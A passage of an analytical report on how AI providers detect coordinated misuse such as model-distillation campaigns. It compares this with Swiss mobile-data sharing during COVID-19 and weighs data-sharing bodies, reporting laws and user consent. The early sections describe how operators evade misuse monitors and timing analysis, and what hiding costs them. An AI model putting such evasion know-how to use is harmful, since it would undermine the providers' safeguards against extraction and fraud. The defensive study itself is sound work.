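Ordinary users also behave alike, for instance when a class does the same homework, and this limits what such a monitor can detect. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. In one test, harmless users who put a set of maths problems to a model from 3 or 10 accounts set off the alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. This method may be unable to distinguish campaigns like Moonshot's, which pass on real customers' requests, from ordinary use.

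Timing can provide further evidence. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that assigns each request to an account. This software often leaves regular patterns in when requests start and answers finish. For some kinds of software, a provider that had identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts could use timing to help find the rest within 20 minutes. For example, when the software picked an account at random for each request, the remaining campaign accounts ranked above unrelated ones at least 92% of the time.

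But a search for simulated campaigns failed on real traffic when it had no known accounts to start from. Timing is therefore more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. It also shows only that accounts share software, so a company that spreads its own work over ten accounts can look exactly like a campaign.

### What it costs to stay hidden

Adapting to avoid detection can make a campaign less effective. In Khilar's tests, a small model gained 10.4 percentage points on a maths test from 3,000 requests in an easily detected campaign. The best campaign that evaded every monitor gained 4.4 points, or 42% as much, because requests that looked ordinary were less useful for training. This evidence comes from only one small model and one test with 400 problems. The finding also doesn't apply to companies that can pass on their own customers' requests, because they have a large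 supply of useful requests that look ordinary.

Hiding from the timing analysis could also slow an operator down. Khilar found a way to hide that did not slow the operator when the provider's limits on each account were loose. When the limits were tight and the operator could send few requests at once, the same method reduced the operator's speed to 55 to 61% of normal. A provider can therefore make hiding slow operators down more by tightening its limits, although this would also affect honest customers with heavy use.

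Anthropic has tried to make distillation more expensive. It reports that since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, using a classifier that it says has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Providers that earn money from suspicious traffic have a reason not to examine it closely, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

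Bans are also harder to escape when a provider identifies the organisation behind the accounts, because replacing a $5 account is easier than hiding a company's involvement once investigators know what to look for. Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one by one, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

The methods that work best against adaptive operators therefore use records of individual accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor reads every user's conversations and keeps suspicious ones to compare with those of other users. Like Clio with its account links switched on, it monitors individual accounts, so a provider could not run it on anonymous daily totals. Such totals can still reveal operators who have not adapted, or show that use has returned after a ban.

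## Who may see the statistics, and what users agreed to

Outsiders can check or use a warning of misuse only if the AI provider lets them see its statistics. Swisscom began sharing its data with the Swiss government in March 2020, for a purpose that had little to do with forecasting. The sharing led to a legal review and a public argument, which make it fairly clear what people accepted and what they objected to.

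### What the Swiss health office saw

Daniel Koch of the Federal Office of Public Health (BAG) announced on 19 March that the office planned to study mobile phone data, according to *Analysis of mobile phone data during the COVID-19 pandemic in Switzerland* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Walder Wyss. The government banned public gatherings of more than five people on 21 March (20 March according to Persson and colleagues). The BAG's *New Coronavirus* (2020) explains that the office wanted to know whether people were obeying the ban, so it asked for access to Swisscom's Mobility Insights platform.

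The health office used an existing commercial platform. Swisscom mentions earlier projects in the towns of Montreux and Pully, and its *Mobility Insights* advertises the data to businesses in tourism, advertising and retail.

The most exact description of the office's access is in a document from the EDÖB, Switzerland's data protection commissioner, titled *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) betreffend Nutzung der Mobility Insights Plattform von Swisscom*, which Swisscom wrote on 3 April 2020. The office could see the average distance people travelled each day. It also received maps of how many SIM cards were in certain public places during a given hour, covering six cantons on 20 and 23 March. Swisscom made these maps itself and handed over no location records. Only one person at the office had access to the platform.

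The maps came from the same nightly records as the trip counts. Swisscom's software replaced every SIM card's number with a code and counted the cards in squares of 100 by 100 metres, leaving out squares with fewer than 20. The results reached the office at least eight hours after the events, and officials usually described them as a day old.

These limits kept the office from following anyone, but they also made the maps a crude test of the ban. The maps would miss an illegal picnic of eight friends but show twenty people waiting lawfully, well apart, at tram stops. The position estimates were also typically off by more than the width of a square. Swisscom said it did not analyse residential areas or business premises, but it could not have cleanly separated a park from the flats beside it.

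The office reported that far fewer people were on the move than before the ban. One example was a zoo with hardly any visitors after 14 March. But the zoo had closed that day, a week before the ban, so its lack of visitors could not show whether the ban was working. The office could use the maps to see that public places had emptied, but not to find out the reason.

### The legal review

Swisscom relied on Article 45b of the Telecommunications Act. The article, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Telecommunications Act* (1997), lets phone companies process customers' location data for phone services and billing. For any other service, they need customers' consent or must process the data "in anonymised form". Swisscom had not asked for consent, so the arrangement was lawful only if the data were anonymous.

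The commissioner asked Swisscom for an explanation on 25 March and received replies on 27 March and 2 April. EDÖB's *Zugang des BAG zu visualisierten Daten der Swisscom datenschutzrechtlich erlaubt* (2020), published on 3 April, concluded that the health office had access only to anonymised data and that the arrangement was lawful.

This was a quick review that relied heavily on Swisscom's account. Swisscom had not described its organisational safeguards, such as who inside the company could do what. The commissioner saw no reason to suspect obvious defects, partly because the platform had been running for several years. Some people had sent in reports contradicting Swisscom's account, but the commissioner could not substantiate them and did not open a formal investigation. The preliminary inquiry included a visit to the health office, according to the EDÖB's annual report for 2020/21. The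 review is therefore good evidence of what the health office could see, but weaker evidence of what happened inside Swisscom.

The commissioner also described the coded records as pseudonymised, so Swisscom had to process data that were not yet anonymous to produce anonymous statistics. The commissioner accepted this because the records were coded as early as technically possible and only the final statistics left the company.

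The review came after the sharing had begun. On 27 March, Walder Wyss wrote that the health office had been receiving data for several days. According to GPK's *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen* (2021), the commissioner later told a parliamentary committee that the government had forgotten to involve the data protection office at the start. Once officials noticed how much the public cared about data protection, they consulted the commissioner early in other projects.

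### The argument over surveillance

The newspaper Le Temps reported that Swisscom would tell the authorities where more than 20 phones had gathered, and some people feared state surveillance. In Swissinfo's *Mobile phone data show Swiss are keeping their distance*, Koch insists this was "not surveillance", because nobody could follow phone users live. Health minister Alain Berset also ruled out real-time monitoring of individuals. He said a few people at the office had access, whereas Swisscom's FAQ mentions only one.

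The critics objected more to the secrecy than to the maps. In a joint statement on 6 April, Amnesty International and two Swiss groups, one for digital rights and one for consumers, considered this kind of tracking suited to the situation (Amnesty International, *Suisse : surveillance digitale pour lutter contre le coronavirus*, 2020). But the health office had refused to publish the order behind the tracking, and the digital rights group had started a freedom-of-information procedure to obtain it. The commissioner also complained that the public information was sparse and hard to locate, and asked for more detail, so Swisscom wrote its FAQ.

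The groups were much more worried about calls for the authorities to trace infected people's contacts through six months of phone records. The groups called this a massive intrusion into private life, and also useless, because a radio cell can cover several hundred metres in a city and several kilometres in the countryside. Walder Wyss likewise considered anonymous statistics appropriate but doubted that tracking individuals would be proportionate.

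Two terms of the arrangement addressed such fears. The health office's access would end no later than when the government repealed the ban on gatherings. Customers could also use Swisscom's website or hotline to opt their SIM cards out of the analyses. Customers were still included by default, though, and those who had never heard of the platform were unlikely to opt out.

### The researchers' separate use

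The health office checked afterwards whether people had obeyed a rule, and neither it nor Swisscom described the data as a way to predict cases. Persson and colleagues predicted cases in a separate study, with approval from an ethics board. Their success therefore doesn't show that the health office had an early warning in March 2020.

The difference also affects how far the arrangement can serve as a precedent. According to Privacy International's *Switzerland*, Swisscom said that the data for the authorities could not be used for other purposes or merged with other datasets. The researchers had to merge trip data with case counts. This did not necessarily break the promise, because their use was separate from the authorities' and totals for whole cantons carry little risk of identifying anyone. But customers who had read only the announcements about gatherings would not have expected it.

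### Why an AI provider is harder to check

Persson and colleagues describe the phone data as covering every operator's customers, but Swisscom's FAQ describes the records as coming from Swisscom's own customers, and the commissioner also refers to Swisscom subscribers. Swisscom is the more direct source on its own network, so the trip counts may have covered a large sample of the population rather than nearly everyone. This would matter little for the forecasts, because Swisscom's customers probably changed their travel much as other people did.

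An AI provider can't assume that its customers resemble those of its competitors, because operators choose a provider partly for its safeguards, as Zhipu did. Contracts can create further gaps, because a provider that promises a business customer not to analyse its conversations has to leave them out of the counts. Hackers using that customer's stolen API key could then go unnoticed.

The Swiss government published case counts by canton, and Swisscom had no influence over them. Persson and colleagues also published their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the analysis. An AI provider usually produces both the usage counts and the list of confirmed misuse. If it groups accounts wrongly, the same error can affect both and make them agree. Outsiders could not detect this error from the published totals.

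Providers release some statistics. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic tells users that it may share aggregate findings with outside groups or the public. Outsiders can study those findings, but Anthropic decides which questions to answer and when. A bank that wanted the number of Polish parcel requests every morning would need a different agreement.

### What providers already share

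The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
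- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks

Usage statistics are not on the list. A surge of accounts collecting answers for illicit distillation would probably count as a threat, but the Polish parcel messages probably would not, because the fraudsters use the model as any customer might and harm people outside the service.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. One is to improve systems that detect abnormal behaviour or possible misuse. If members added counts to the list of what they share, the existing rules would let them use each other's counts to improve their alarms.

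The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and safety methods, and that this has helped them make their systems safer. The update contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning from one company led another to stop misuse. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and to build channels to governments.

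Distillation has pushed competitors to cooperate more closely. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information on Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a US think tank that supports the plan, describes it as covering detection and public reporting.

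Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies have also gone directly to governments. He notes that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that buying records of conversations from third parties remains hard to prevent. Sharing usage statistics would not reveal such purchases.

### What the law makes them report

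The Forum distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event. Reporting is often compulsory, but it comes too late to serve as an early warning.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

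None of these duties requires a provider to hand over regular usage statistics. A company that saw the Polish count jump from 400 to 1,150 would not have to report it, because a surge is not an incident. Even confirmed parcel fraud would probably not have to be reported, since the laws mainly cover deaths, serious injuries and damage on a very large scale.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require larger online platforms and search engines to publish every six months their average number of monthly users in the EU. These figures are far too coarse, and published too infrequently, to reveal a campaign of coordinated misuse.

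The Forum argues against requiring companies to report every anomaly and near miss. It says companies might flood the authorities with reports of little value, and would share less with each other if sharing triggered a legal duty. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow rules. But the argument fits what is known about alarms. If 87% of a provider's alarms are false, a regulator that received all of them would spend most of its time on false alarms.

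### What users agreed to

Nobody asked Swisscom's customers individually whether the health office or the researchers could use their data, and AI providers don't ask each user about usage statistics either. *Estimating the effect of mobility on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* used data from people who had joined a research panel and agreed to share their movements. A few thousand volunteers can represent how a country travels, but a panel would not work for detecting coordinated misuse because the people a provider is looking for would not volunteer.

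An opt-out would also weaken misuse detection, because fraud rings would be the first to use it. By contrast, if 5% of Swisscom's customers opt out and they travel like everyone else, trip counts fall by 5% and week-to-week percentage changes stay the same. An AI provider could let people opt out of published statistics while still monitoring misuse internally, but the published count would then miss some of the accounts that matter most.

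#### The case for using the data anyway

Users accept terms that prohibit misuse, and privacy policies state that the provider analyses how they use the service. Anthropic's explanation of Clio also states that a small number of authorised staff can link the results of safety runs to individual accounts. These disclosures are at least as open as Swisscom's were before the commissioner intervened. Notice of this kind is weaker than consent, because few people read such pages and the only way to refuse is to stop using the service.

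The EU's GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, if the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The regulation's introduction gives fraud prevention as an example. Users can object, and the company must then show that its reasons are strong enough to continue. A provider that counts requests to find a fraud ring has a good argument that it has a legitimate interest, especially if it deletes the intermediate records quickly.

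The customers who receive the false parcel messages have no contract with the AI provider and can't opt out of the fraud. Group statistics are also less intrusive than reading conversations, which providers already do when an account looks suspicious. Investigators may read fewer innocent people's conversations if a count helps them choose better where to look. This benefit disappears if the provider adds the alarm without dropping any of its existing checks.

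#### The case against

Conversations reveal more about people than trips do. A conversation may contain a person's symptoms, debts or doubts about a marriage, and the software has to process all of it to decide which category to count the conversation in. Swiss law treats location data as sensitive enough to need its own rule, Article 45b, but that rule does not cover what people write to an AI model.

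The purpose is different too, although the health office, like an AI provider, was checking whether people obeyed a rule. The health office could not identify anyone who had broken the rule, and because its data was at least eight hours old, it could not send the police to a gathering. An AI provider wants its data as early as possible, can open the accounts behind a surge, and intends to ban some of the people it measures.

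This difference matters in European law. The GDPR gives companies more freedom to reuse personal data for statistics, but according to its introduction, this doesn't cover using the results to support decisions about a particular person. A provider could rely on this freedom to publish monthly totals for researchers, but would need another legal basis, such as legitimate interest, if it used the same totals to choose accounts for investigation.

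Some people may avoid asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a drug if they think their questions feed a warning system. The Swiss case cannot show how large this effect would be. The platform recorded only where phones were, so nobody could avoid it by saying less on the phone, and Swisscom's FAQ does not give the number of customers who opted out.

Anonymous statistics can still harm groups. If a provider warns banks about a surge in parcel messages in Polish, no bank learns any user's name, but a bank might start delaying payments by its Polish-speaking customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. If only 13% of alarms are real, most such warnings would cast suspicion on a group for no reason. Data protection law offers little help, because it protects identifiable people and the published count identifies nobody. A provider could reduce the harm if its warning described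 the messages instead of the people who might be sending them.

The statistics may also come to be used for other purposes. Within weeks of the first Swiss maps, some people wanted to use phone records to trace contacts. Walder Wyss warned that the analysis should last only as long as the emergency and not become the norm, and the health office's access had a set end date. AI misuse has no comparable end point, so a provider would have to set an end date itself, for instance by closing the system after a year unless an outside review found that it had caught something other methods missed.

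### Options for access

If a provider published its totals, anyone could compare them with bank fraud reports or police figures, as Persson and colleagues compared trips with cases. But operators could watch the totals too, and competitors would learn which uses were growing. Publishing the figures three months late would remove much of this risk, but also the early warning. Researchers could still test whether a rise in AI use comes before a rise in harm, which nobody has yet done.

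A trusted intermediary could combine counts from several providers and notice a campaign that an operator had divided among them. The providers would first have to agree on common categories, since one company's "parcel messages" might include customer complaints that another counts separately. The intermediary would also hold commercially valuable data from competing providers, so it would need strict rules on what it returned to each.

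One candidate to receive the statistics is the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. It would be modelled on a US body that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The companies may trust such a body enough to give it their counts, but the public would have less reason to trust it, because the companies would control the body that checks their own counts.

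A regulator with the power to inspect the logs could check those figures properly and compare them with incident reports that companies do not publish. But it might ask for names whenever a count rose, and a government could use the same power to look for critics or migrants. The Swiss terms offer a partial safeguard, since the health office received finished statistics for one stated purpose and could not open the records behind them. A regulator that can inspect the logs would need a separate team to check them, with no authority to pass on information about users.

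Providers could instead keep their counts and share only alerts. If investigators confirmed that a surge came from a fraud ring, they could send other companies the message template and the payment pattern. Sharing alerts reveals little about ordinary users and fits most easily into what the Forum already does, but it also spreads false alarms. If the provider in the earlier example passed on all 115 of its alarms to three others, they would receive 345 alerts, 300 of them false, and an innocent customer might lose access to four services at once. Sharing only confirmed cases would avoid most of this but shorten the lead time. Each company should do its own investigation before it bans anyone, and give the customer a way to appeal.
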